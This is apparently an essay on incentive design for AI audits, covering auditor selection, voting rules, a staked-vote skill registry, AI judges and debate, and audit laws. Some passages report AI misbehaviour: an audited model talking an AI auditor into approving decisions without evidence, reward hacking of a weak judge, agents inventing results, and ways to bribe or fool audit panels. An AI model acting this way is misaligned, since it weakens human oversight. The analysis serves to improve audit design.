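The same could happen with AI. Suppose that five adjudicators require 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% certainty to uphold a flag, and that a particular flag is 64% certain to be right. The developer and the person who reported the fault each strike two adjudicators. If both know how much certainty each adjudicator requires, the developer strikes the two who require least and the reporter strikes the two who require most. The one who requires 60% remains and upholds the flag. If only the developer knows, the reporter strikes two of the other three at random, and the chance that the flag is upheld falls to one in three.

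Arbitrators also have a reason to be slightly more industry-friendly than their competitors so that firms don't strike them, which tilts the whole pool toward industry. Egan and colleagues fitted a model to the data and estimated that selecting arbitrators without the parties' input would raise the average award by $60,000. About 40% of this increase would come from removing the competition to please firms. They also estimated that doubling arbitrators' fees would lower awards by $45,000, because each appointment would be more valuable to them. These dollar figures depend on the model's estimate of what arbitrators consider fair, so they are less certain than the evidence about who gets chosen.

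A fixed salary doesn't solve the problem by itself. Federal judges earn the same however many cases they hear, yet some have competed for cases. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) describes how the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology company, came to handle 44% of American patent cases in the first half of 2015. Patent owners could sue almost anywhere, and in this district they could more or less choose their judge by picking a courthouse from a drop-down menu. The district's judges ended only 0.8% of cases by summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that usually helps the defendant, compared with 3.7% elsewhere. One judge said openly that he had "sought out patent cases". Klerman and Reilly think the judges wanted prestige and business for the local economy.

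In 2017 the Supreme Court restricted where patent owners could sue. The district's share then fell to about 10%, according to Patent Progress' *Forum Selling and Judge Shopping* (2020). Restricting choice probably works better than assigning cases by lottery within a court. Klerman and Reilly point out that Delaware, another popular district, had only four judges and already assigned cases at random. A lottery among three AI adjudicators would likewise achieve little if all three wanted the same party's business.

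The evidence is less settled for disputes over internet domain names. The trademark owner who complains chooses the organisation that appoints the arbitrator. Early studies found that the two organisations where complainants won more often took most of the market, while a third organisation left the market in under two years. A later statistical analysis by Kesan and Gallo concluded that efficiency mattered more than bias. Klerman and Reilly find this hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, but suggest that the system may have improved over time.

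They do not object when two well-informed parties choose a judge together, because both then want one who is fair and efficient. In AI, an independent researcher or a dismissed engineer will rarely know the adjudicators as well as the developer does, so it is safer for a third party to assign the case and for the adjudicator to be paid the same whoever wins and however many cases he attracts.

### One investigator or two advocates

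The adjudicator also needs someone to gather evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be hard to motivate a neutral investigator to look at both sides.

Suppose an investigator can search for evidence that a flag is right and for evidence that it has an innocent explanation. Each search costs her $50,000 and succeeds half the time, independently of the other. If she finds evidence on only one side, the adjudicator rules for that side. If she finds evidence on both sides or neither, he leaves things as they are. She earns a reward when her work leads to a ruling.

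One search leads to a ruling 50% of the time. Two searches lead to a ruling only if exactly one succeeds, which also happens 50% of the time, so the second search costs her $50,000 and gains her nothing, however large the reward. Worse, if she already has evidence for one side, she would rather not find any for the other.

Now suppose two advocates each search one side, and each is rewarded only when the ruling favors her side. If both search, each wins 25% of the time, so a reward of $200,000 covers the cost of her search. The adjudicator pays $100,000 on average, which equals the cost of the two searches. He could instead pay the investigator for the evidence itself, if the contract allowed it. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the theory to such contracts and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

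Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found another advantage, which is that an adjudicator can learn from an advocate's silence. Take a system with one flag, which is 64% likely to be faulty. Suppose the developer, which holds the records, can prove a sound system sound 80% of the time, while the auditor can prove a fault only 40% of the time. If neither produces proof, the chance of a fault becomes

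(0.64 × 0.6) / (0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.2) = 84%.

The developer would probably have cleared itself if it could, so even the adjudicator who needs 80% certainty now upholds the flag. An investigator who finds proof 60% of the time, whatever the truth, is on average as well informed as the two advocates. But when she finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still 64%. An adjudicator who weighs errors equally is wrong in 14% of all cases if he relies on her, compared with 7% if he hears the two advocates. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the side that could most easily meet it.

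This works for claims that records can settle, such as whether the developer ran a test or whether its monitor covered a particular use. It works badly for the claim that a model never hides its intentions, because even an honest developer could not prove that claim.

Advocates also need comparable resources. If the developer can pay for a search and the other side can't, the adjudicator in the example hears only evidence against the flag and never upholds it. An adversarial system for AI would need a publicly funded advocate to argue for the suspicion, with a right to see the developer's records.

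### Majority or unanimity

A panel is harder to influence than one adjudicator. But requiring a unanimous vote to find against a developer can put innocent developers at greater risk, even though the rule seems to protect them. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* for jurors who vote strategically.

Suppose a panel of three can uphold a suspicion only by unanimous vote. A fault is as likely as not, each member independently reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, and all of them consider wrongly upholding a suspicion as bad as wrongly dismissing one. A member's vote matters only if the other two vote to uphold. If they vote honestly, both must have read the evidence as showing a fault. Even if she read it the other way, the readings are two to one in favor of a fault, which makes the chance of a fault 80%, so she does better to vote against her own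 reading.

If all three members reason like this, their votes become less informative. In equilibrium, a member who sees no fault still votes to uphold 29% of the time, and in a panel of 11 this rises to 79%.

| Panel size | Majority: chance of either error | Unanimity, honest votes: false accusation / missed fault | Unanimity, strategic votes: false accusation / missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.8% / 49% | 7.9% / 37% |
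| 5 | 5.8% | 0.03% / 67% | 11.1% / 37% |
| 11 | 1.2% | Almost 0 / 91% | 13.7% / 37% |

With majority voting, both errors become rarer as the panel grows. With unanimity and strategic votes, false accusations become more common and approach 16%.

The result depends on members voting without sharing what they know. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) models trials in which jurors can communicate before voting, or in which a mistrial is possible. It finds general conditions under which jurors would vote honestly, and unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule.

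*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave partial support to each side. In its laboratory experiments, groups of three or six people made a decision like a jury's. Under unanimity, many voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, the groups convicted wrongly less often under unanimity than under majority rule.

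In AI audits, corruption is a stronger argument against requiring unanimity than strategic voting is. Suppose each of five panel members has a 10% chance of wanting a job at the developer badly enough to vote its way. If a finding must be unanimous, one such member can block it, and there is a 41% chance that the panel has at least one. Under majority rule, the developer needs at least three such members to block a finding, and the chance of having that many is 0.9%. If members wrote down their first opinions, discussed the case openly and then decided by majority vote, the panel would keep most of the benefit of discussion without giving anyone a veto.

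### Panels that stake money on their verdicts

Some designers of software registries want to replace appointed judges with paid voters. SIGIL is a system for checking "skills", packages of instructions and tools that people add to AI agents. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, describe how it works:

1. Auditors deposit tokens, and at least five of them examine each skill by whatever method they like.
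2. Each votes "safe" or "unsafe" or abstains. Votes count in proportion to the auditor's reputation, and the skill enters the registry if at least 60% of the weight is for "safe".
3. An auditor who voted with the verdict earns up to a base reward, depending on her reputation. One who voted against it loses twice the base reward.
4. If a later re-audit reverses an approval, everyone who voted for it loses twice the base reward again. Of that money, 40% goes to the dissenters, 30% to the person who brought the evidence and 30% to the system's treasury.

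In the researchers' game, one auditor decides whether to vote truthfully while the other 19 always do. The verdict is therefore always right, so a truthful vote earns the reward and a false one costs the auditor twice the base reward. The researchers also assume that any bribe would be smaller than this penalty, so voting truthfully is the only equilibrium.

A simulation of 600 rounds drew five auditors for each round from a pool of 15 honest and five malicious ones. Honest auditors who began with 100 tokens finished with 189, and those who were right 80% of the time finished with 148. Auditors who voted correctly 30% of the time lost all their tokens.

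The simulation, however, rewards auditors for correct votes, while the real rule rewards them for matching the panel's verdict. The two differ whenever most of a panel is wrong. With five malicious auditors among 20, at least three land on the same panel in 7% of draws. Until reputations diverge, they can approve a harmful skill, and the honest members are penalized for voting against it.

Even when no auditor is malicious, the rule can penalize the one who knows most. Suppose an auditor with the highest reputation has found a subtle fault and is 90% sure the skill is unsafe. She thinks there is only a 30% chance that the panel will agree, because the others use weaker tests. In base rewards, voting "unsafe" earns her an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1, and voting "safe" earns her an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. She therefore votes "safe", for the same reason that auditors paid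 to agree with each other hide surprising findings.

The prospect of a re-audit may not give her enough reason to dissent. If she is the only dissenter among five, a reversal earns her 3.2 base rewards, which is 40% of the eight that the other four forfeit. Leaving reputation aside, dissent pays only if she thinks the chance of a reversal is above 58%. The chance may be much lower if the re-auditors use the same tests that missed the fault the first time.

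A developer could also bribe the panel without spending anything. Suppose it promises each auditor 3.1 base rewards if she votes "safe" and the verdict is "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", an auditor who accepted loses 2 for voting against the panel but collects the 3.1, which leaves her with 1.1, slightly more than the 1 she would have earned by voting "unsafe". If the verdict is "safe", she earns 1 instead of losing 2. Leaving aside the risk of a re-audit, "safe" is the better vote whatever the others do, so everyone votes "safe" and the developer never has to pay. SIGIL publicly records each auditor's vote, which makes the promise easier to enforce. A secret ballot would help prevent this kind of bribery, but it would also make individual auditors less accountable.

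Reputation weights protect the panel against newcomers but not against established auditors. With 40% malicious auditors and new accounts limited to a tenth of the maximum weight, Shen and colleagues found that panels approved a harmful skill only 0.84% of the time. If every vote counted equally, malicious auditors making up 40% of a large pool would hold at least three of five seats on 32% of panels. An attacker who first built a good record could come much closer to that 32%. The limit also makes it harder for honest newcomers to earn money. A new auditor earns a tenth of the reward for matching the verdict but faces the full penalty for missing it, so she has to match it 95% of the time to avoid a loss. The simulation leaves this out because it pays everyone at the top rate from the start.

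Outside checks could remove much of the need to assume an honest majority. If a trusted team re-examined a random share of skills, and its answers determined the pay for votes on those skills, the auditor who found the subtle fault would vote "unsafe" once the share exceeded a third. If unchecked votes earned a flat fee, a much smaller share would be enough to make her vote honestly.

### Who rules on AI audit findings now

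When someone finds a fault in a leading AI model today, the developer usually decides what to do about it. The table compares three examples from OpenAI with SIGIL.

| Suspicion | Who raises it | Who rules on it | Is the judge separate from the finder? | Is the judge separate from the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alert of 27 June 2026 | An automated monitor | OpenAI's on-call staff | Yes | No |
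| Faults found in the embedded pilot | Transluce | OpenAI's managers and its Safety and Security Committee | Yes | No, although the committee is independent of management |
| Claims in California's lawsuit | The state's attorney general | A court | Yes | Yes |
| A harmful skill in SIGIL | The auditors | The same auditors, by vote | No | Yes, unless the developer bribes them |

The finder and the judge are thus already separate in all three OpenAI cases. Usually, though, no judge is both independent of the developer and able to rule before damage occurs. The court in California is independent, but the state sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Regulators could play this role where the law gives them the power, and some developers may eventually let AI systems make the first ruling.

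An auditor who rules on her own flags has already decided they are worth raising, and her reputation suffers if she drops them. A separate judge is an improvement only if he examines the evidence himself. If he trusts her summary, he upholds the same 45 false flags. He therefore needs her working papers and enough technical help to question them.

### Appeals and published reasons

An appeal can correct the errors of a poorly chosen first adjudicator if both sides can appeal. For example, 80 of 125 flags might be real faults, with the loser always appealing and the appeal panel reaching the right answer 90% of the time. If the first adjudicator upholds all 125 flags, the developers appeal, and the panel upholds 72 real faults and four or five false accusations. If he dismisses all 125, the auditors appeal and the result is the same. But if only developers can appeal, the dismissals are final,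 including those of all 80 real faults. An adjudicator who dislikes being overruled would also learn that dismissing a flag is safer than upholding it.

To discourage hopeless appeals, the designer could charge the loser for the second examination, as SIGIL does when a challenge fails. The fee should be low enough for an individual researcher to risk, or a public fund could cover it for cases with reasonable evidence.

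Adjudicators can also avoid review by choosing the kind of decision they make. Klerman and Reilly found that courts competing for cases relied on procedural decisions that higher courts can hardly review, such as refusing to grant summary judgment. Even direct orders from higher courts may have limited effect. The law firm Troutman (2022) reported that two Texas judges rarely let patent cases move elsewhere, despite numerous appeal decisions ordering transfers. A company committee could likewise avoid review by asking for more tests until the model has been released. A deadline would prevent this if any suspicion still undecided by then counted as dismissed and could be appealed.

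Appeals are easier to judge when adjudicators publish their reasons. Egan and colleagues could measure which side arbitrators tended to favor because FINRA publishes the awards from thousands of cases. Adjudicators in AI audits will decide far fewer. If one upholds 60% of comparable flags and another upholds 40%, each must make about 50 rulings before the difference clearly exceeds chance. With only a handful of rulings a year, outsiders will have to rely on the published reasoning rather than on statistics.

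An adjudicator's reasons for a ruling would be most useful if they stated separately how likely he thought a fault was and how certain he had to be to uphold a flag. If he dismissed a flag because he put the chance of a fault at 30%, an auditor can challenge his reading of the evidence. If he put it at 64% but required 80%, the dispute is about how much a missed fault matters, which a regulator or legislature could settle in advance for every case. OpenAI's committee, which outsiders criticise for explaining too little, could publish both numbers for each decision without revealing how any model works.

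## Using AI systems as auditors and judges

An AI developer can produce far more evidence than human auditors and adjudicators can read. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", Mother Jones reported. They considered those agents much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

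Even so, AI agents can find faults that people would miss. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to make AI systems misbehave, with and without help from AI agents. The help raised their success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%. It also led each auditor to try a wider range of attacks, although the agents' suggestions could narrow what they tried next.

Someone also has to check the agents. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents analysed data, and some trial runs produced confident reports with invented results. The study therefore used another model to read the full record of every run and discarded the runs that failed this check. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an automated auditor's results can depend on the background material it receives, and some planned tests are missing because the auditor model refused to run them. An audit report should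 list such refusals so that nobody mistakes a missing test for a clean result.

### What training rewards

A human auditor may soften a report to keep a client, but a trained model has no income to protect, so "incentive" needs another meaning here. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour if its training makes that behaviour more likely. During training, a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more common. A model can have an incentive in this sense without knowing about the score or wanting anything.

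Fining a finished model therefore achieves nothing. Audit designers have to consider what the model's training rewarded and what the people who trained it stood to gain. A company that sells AI auditors to developers has the same incentive to make them lenient as a human auditor has to be lenient.

The game that Agarwal and colleagues study is an inspection game with training rewards in place of money. A solver model answers questions, and an auditor model decides which answers to challenge. Unlike the inspector in the earlier example, the auditor also pays a penalty for challenging a good answer. In equilibrium,

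share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of a challenge) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

In the earlier example, with a reward of 5, a cost of 1 and no penalty for false alarms, 80% of answers are good. If the trainers add a penalty of 3 to discourage false alarms, the share of good answers falls to 4/8 = 50%, because challenging answers is now worthwhile only when more of them are bad.

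The overseer's own payoffs differ from the rewards she sets for the two models. In the paper's example, she assigns 1 to a good answer that the auditor doesn't flag, 0.5 to a bad answer that it catches, 0.1 to a refusal to answer, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1 to a missed bad answer. The table applies these values to three auditors, assuming that 10% of answers are bad and that training gives the auditor 1 point per catch and nothing else. The first auditor has the error rates from the running example.

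| Auditor | Its average training reward | Average value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of bad answers, challenges 5% of good ones | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Challenges nothing | 0 | 0.80 |
| Challenges everything | 0.10 | −0.22 |

Training would push the auditor towards challenging everything, which is worse for the overseer than having no auditor.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the rewards change during training. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models under it for a while and measures the value to the overseer on separate tasks. It then picks the sets that have done well more often, but keeps trying those it has little data on.

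They tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model, as both solver and auditor. The solver could write a program or decline, and the auditor could write a test to expose a bug or decline. At the start, 61.9% of the solver's responses were wrong programs. After 80 rounds, this had fallen to 28.6% with changing rewards but was still about 60% under each of three methods with fixed rewards.

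The improvement carried over only partly to 400 tasks from another collection. The solver gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. But it declined so often that it solved fewer tasks, and by the overseer's own values it did worse than the original model. Each method had only one training run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

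The larger difficulty for audits is that the controller relied on tests that showed which programs were wrong, and nobody has such a test for whether a model would hide its intentions.

An AI auditor that is no longer being trained has one advantage over a human inspector, who has less reason to look for faults as they become rare. The model keeps challenging the same kinds of answer, so using it works like committing to an inspection rate, as long as nobody retrains it or changes its instructions.

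### Auditors that miss the same faults

Once a regulator has one AI auditor, running another costs little, but as with human auditors, the second adds little if both miss the same faults. If each auditor misses a share m of faults and the correlation between their misses is r, then

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m).

Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of faulty systems. If their errors are independent, 4% of faulty systems get past both, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Out of 100 faulty systems, the first auditor misses 20, and the second finds 16 of those in the independent case but only 8 in the correlated one.

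A weaker auditor can therefore be the better second choice. If the first auditor misses 20% of faults and the second misses half, independently of the first, together they miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. That is less than the 12% missed when the second auditor is stronger but its errors are correlated with the first's. A regulator should choose the second auditor by how many of the faults missed by the first it finds, even if its overall score is lower.

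Models share errors to a surprising degree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A standard formula from survey sampling converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

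At that correlation, even a thousand judges would amount to fewer than three independent votes.

Agreement among such judges can be misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. A regulator facing new questions can't just use the best model, because without an answer key she can't tell which one it is.

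Choosing a second auditor from another company may not make its errors much more independent of the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

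AI judges may share errors even when they are different types of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions, and found that they erred on the same cases. Disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference answers may explain some of this. If a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the question right will appear to share an error.

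Two auditors can make the same errors even if they have no components in common. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone. A regulator should therefore measure how much two auditors' errors overlap by planting known faults and counting how many both miss.

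### Grading an auditor's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes that every audit of an AI agent report three grades for independence. A system's "substrate" is the paper's term for the components it depends on, such as its model and tools.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What an AI auditor shares with the audited system | Where the evidence comes from |
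|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Model, tools, safeguards and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
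| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No trained component, and the data reach the auditor by a separate route | Records made in a protected environment, so that nobody can invent them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, if a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor runs the developer's own model (0) on the system's own account of its behaviour (0), the audit gets a 0. If a company won't reveal which components it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. A named person must also sign the audit's conclusion and have the power to withhold it.

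Ghanem and Al-Bander compare arrangements by calculating what share of the faults missed by the audited system would be reported. In one arrangement, an internal team uses a second AI agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. They assume that 90% of this agent's misses have causes it shares with the audited system, so it catches only 9.9% of the faults that system missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what the agent finds, so 5.9% of the missed faults are reported. If someone has altered the logs, the team finds nothing.

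In this calculation, an outside firm using the same model family, but with tamper-evident records, reveals 8.9% of the hardest faults. An internal team with a different model, automatic checks and fully protected records reveals 51.6%. The internal team would have to suppress about nine-tenths of its findings before the outside firm revealed more.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from inputs they chose themselves, not from measurements, and other plausible values move the 5.9% to anywhere between 2.0% and 15.7%. They warn against reading the figures as detection rates. The calculation also ignores false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would look excellent. It is more useful as a reminder that an outside firm using the developer's model can share the developer's blind spots.

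Reporting only the lowest of the three grades also loses information. The internal team that finds 51.6% of the hardest faults gets an overall grade of 1, while an audit with a 2 in every column finds 45.8% and gets a 2. Readers should see all three grades.

Evidence can receive a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of thousands of web addresses with a program that stopped reading at about 8 megabytes. For 74 addresses, the record ended exactly at that limit. A signature could prove that nobody had changed such a record, but the rest of the page would still be missing. Each important record should therefore include a note on what it covers and leaves out.

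### Judges that prefer familiar writing

Shared components can also make an AI judge favour one side. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families chose between answers written by other models. A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges rated the same answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

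The order of the answers was a bigger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases, more often than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Newer models may be more consistent than the fairly old ones tested, but an auditor can easily check by presenting every pair in both orders.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges ranked them. Hiding the authors' names from the judges reduced this bias by only about 8%.

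Other data suggest that models share a preference for model-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed 21,828 choices that five models made between human-written and model-written descriptions. On average, the models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The analysis would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

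The experiments differ in their tasks and models, so they don't settle how strongly judges favour their own model family. A shared preference for model-written text is harder to deal with, because a judge from another company would have it too. If a human engineer reports a fault and the developer's model drafts the reply, any AI judge may find the reply more convincing. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced judges' preference for their own text by a third to a half. An adjudicator could do the same with both sides' submissions, keeping the originals in case the rewriting loses a detail.

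### When the audited model may reply

Krishnan's blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a simulation of what happens when the audited model can answer an AI auditor's objections. Its 150 cases covered purchasing, exceptions to access rules and the disclosure of weaknesses in a model. In each case, the audited model made a decision that the evidence fell just short of supporting, and an auditor model gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the audited model then replied and the auditor gave a final verdict.

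In about one case in eight, the auditor first objected, received no new evidence and then approved the decision anyway, sometimes with caveats. In one case, a model had performed poorly for some small businesses. The model defending its release conceded the gap but argued that disclosure and later testing would address it. The auditor wrongly approved none of the 25 cases in which it received no reply. If the true rate had been 12% there too, the chance of seeing no wrong approvals would have been only about 4%, so the reply probably made a difference. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced the failure rate from 12% to 4%.

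Krishnan doesn't name the models, so nobody can tell whether the result applies to models an auditor would use today. The design may also make replies look worse than they are. Every case lacked some necessary evidence, so a reply could mislead the auditor but never correct a mistaken objection. In the running example, if replies removed 12% of the careful auditor's 80 right flags and half of her 45 wrong ones, about 70 right and 22 wrong flags would remain. The share of flags that are right would rise from 64% to 76%, but she would miss ten more faults.

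Krishnan suggests that an auditor should drop an objection only if it receives the missing evidence or explains why that evidence was unnecessary. He admits that this could be too strict, since a good argument may contain no new facts. The auditor could at least publish both verdicts with the reason for the change, so that a human adjudicator can see whether the auditor received new evidence between the two verdicts or only different wording.

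### Debate before a weaker judge

An AI judge may have less information than the models it judges. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue opposite sides before a human or a weaker model. Each side, like a human advocate, has an incentive to expose what the other leaves out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people judge unfamiliar scientific and technical claims. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and people without expertise in the subject decided which claim was true. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single model that argued for one side did not help.

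The human judges were right 57.6% of the time, still only slightly better than a coin toss. Those who were very confident after the debate did better. In a larger group that included people who later discussed their answers, 75% of the very confident judgements were right, but these made up only 28% of the total. An adjudicator could rule on the cases where judges are very confident and order further tests for the rest.

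Weaker AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, while the opposite happened in panels of different models. For human judges, combining separate votes worked best, and discussion added nothing.

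*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second criticised it and a weaker third judged it. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a regulator could test for both conditions before relying on a debate. One critique produced almost all of the benefit, so the regulator might not need several rounds.

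Debate may be more valuable while a model is still learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with its solutions scored by a weaker AI judge that stayed fixed throughout training. When the judge saw only the solutions, its scores kept rising while the solutions got worse, because training rewarded wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

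The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it won almost every debate by writing more, even when the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors fully. Kenton and colleagues could see that the limit worked because the mathematics problems had known answers. A regulator would have to choose a limit by testing it on planted faults, and might still set it too low for a subtle fault that takes several pages to explain.

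## Judging the audit rules now in force by their incentives

Lawmakers have begun writing rules for AI audits, although nobody has much experience of how such audits work. Six questions, taken from the choices discussed so far, help to judge those rules before the results come in:

1. Who appoints the auditor?
2. Who pays her?
3. Who checks her work?
4. Who controls what the public sees?
5. Who rules on her findings?
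6. What happens to the developer after an adverse ruling?

A good answer to one question may not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, an auditor who is independent, well paid and free to publish changes little if nobody has to act on her findings.

### A law with a record: New York's hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity.

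The employer or the software's seller appoints and pays the auditor. Nobody routinely repeats the audit, and the employer publishes the summary. The law sets no limit on how biased the software may be, so nobody rules on the findings. The employer risks a fine only if it skips the audit, the summary or the notice. It also decides whether its software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. An employer gains little by publishing a bad result and may give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. These incentives suggest that many employers will publish nothing.

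In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13. Nobody can tell from this how many of the others broke the law, because some don't use such software and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs.

The New York State Comptroller published stronger evidence in December 2025. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, probably because applicants rarely know why an employer rejected them.

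The fines can add up quickly because each day counts as a separate violation. At up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, a year of unaudited use could cost an employer 500 + 364 × 1,500 = $546,500. If compliance costs $50,000, about a 9% chance of paying the full amount would be enough to deter the employer from skipping the audit. The law's main weakness is therefore that employers are so unlikely to be caught.

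It is easier to explain a failure than to predict one, though, and here the result was already known.

### Six sets of rules compared

The table applies the questions to six sets of rules. The first is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The second and third are California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which became law in September 2026. The fourth is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The fifth is the EU's Digital Services Act, whose Article 37 requires audits of the largest online platforms. The sixth is the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

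| Rules | Who appoints | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who controls publication | Who rules on findings | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nobody named | Developer, which must justify redactions | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | A state agency, which can suspend her | Left to the parties | Nobody, though a court may consider the audit | Nothing directly |
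| California AB 1405 | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | A state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | Developer, which receives the report | Nobody | Nothing for the developer, but the auditor can lose her registration |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Left to the parties | The EU's AI Office can run its own tests | Developer, though the AI Office gets a report | European Commission | Under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
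| Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | European Commission, but not routinely | Platform, though the Commission gets the full report | European Commission | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord | Developer | Left to the parties | Nobody | Left to the parties | A committee of the developer's board | Nothing legally |

None of the six rules requires any of the four changes researchers tested in Gujarat: random assignment, a central fund, a fixed rate of back-checks and pay for accuracy. In practice, the audited company can choose its auditor under all of them. The rules differ most in what a regulator gets to see and what it can do afterwards.

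### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't do the audits for more than ten years in a row. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the year before the audit and must promise not to in the year after. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to say what it will do about the recommendations or to justify doing something else.

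Several of the first reports, which came out in late 2024, gave the platform a negative overall opinion, even though the platform appoints and pays the auditor. Appointment and payment were therefore a poor guide on their own to what auditors would report. One possible reason is that the Commission receives the full report and investigates the same platforms itself, so an auditor who overlooks an obvious breach risks embarrassment. Another is that a negative opinion has little effect on the platform until the Commission acts, so the platform has less reason to press for a better one.

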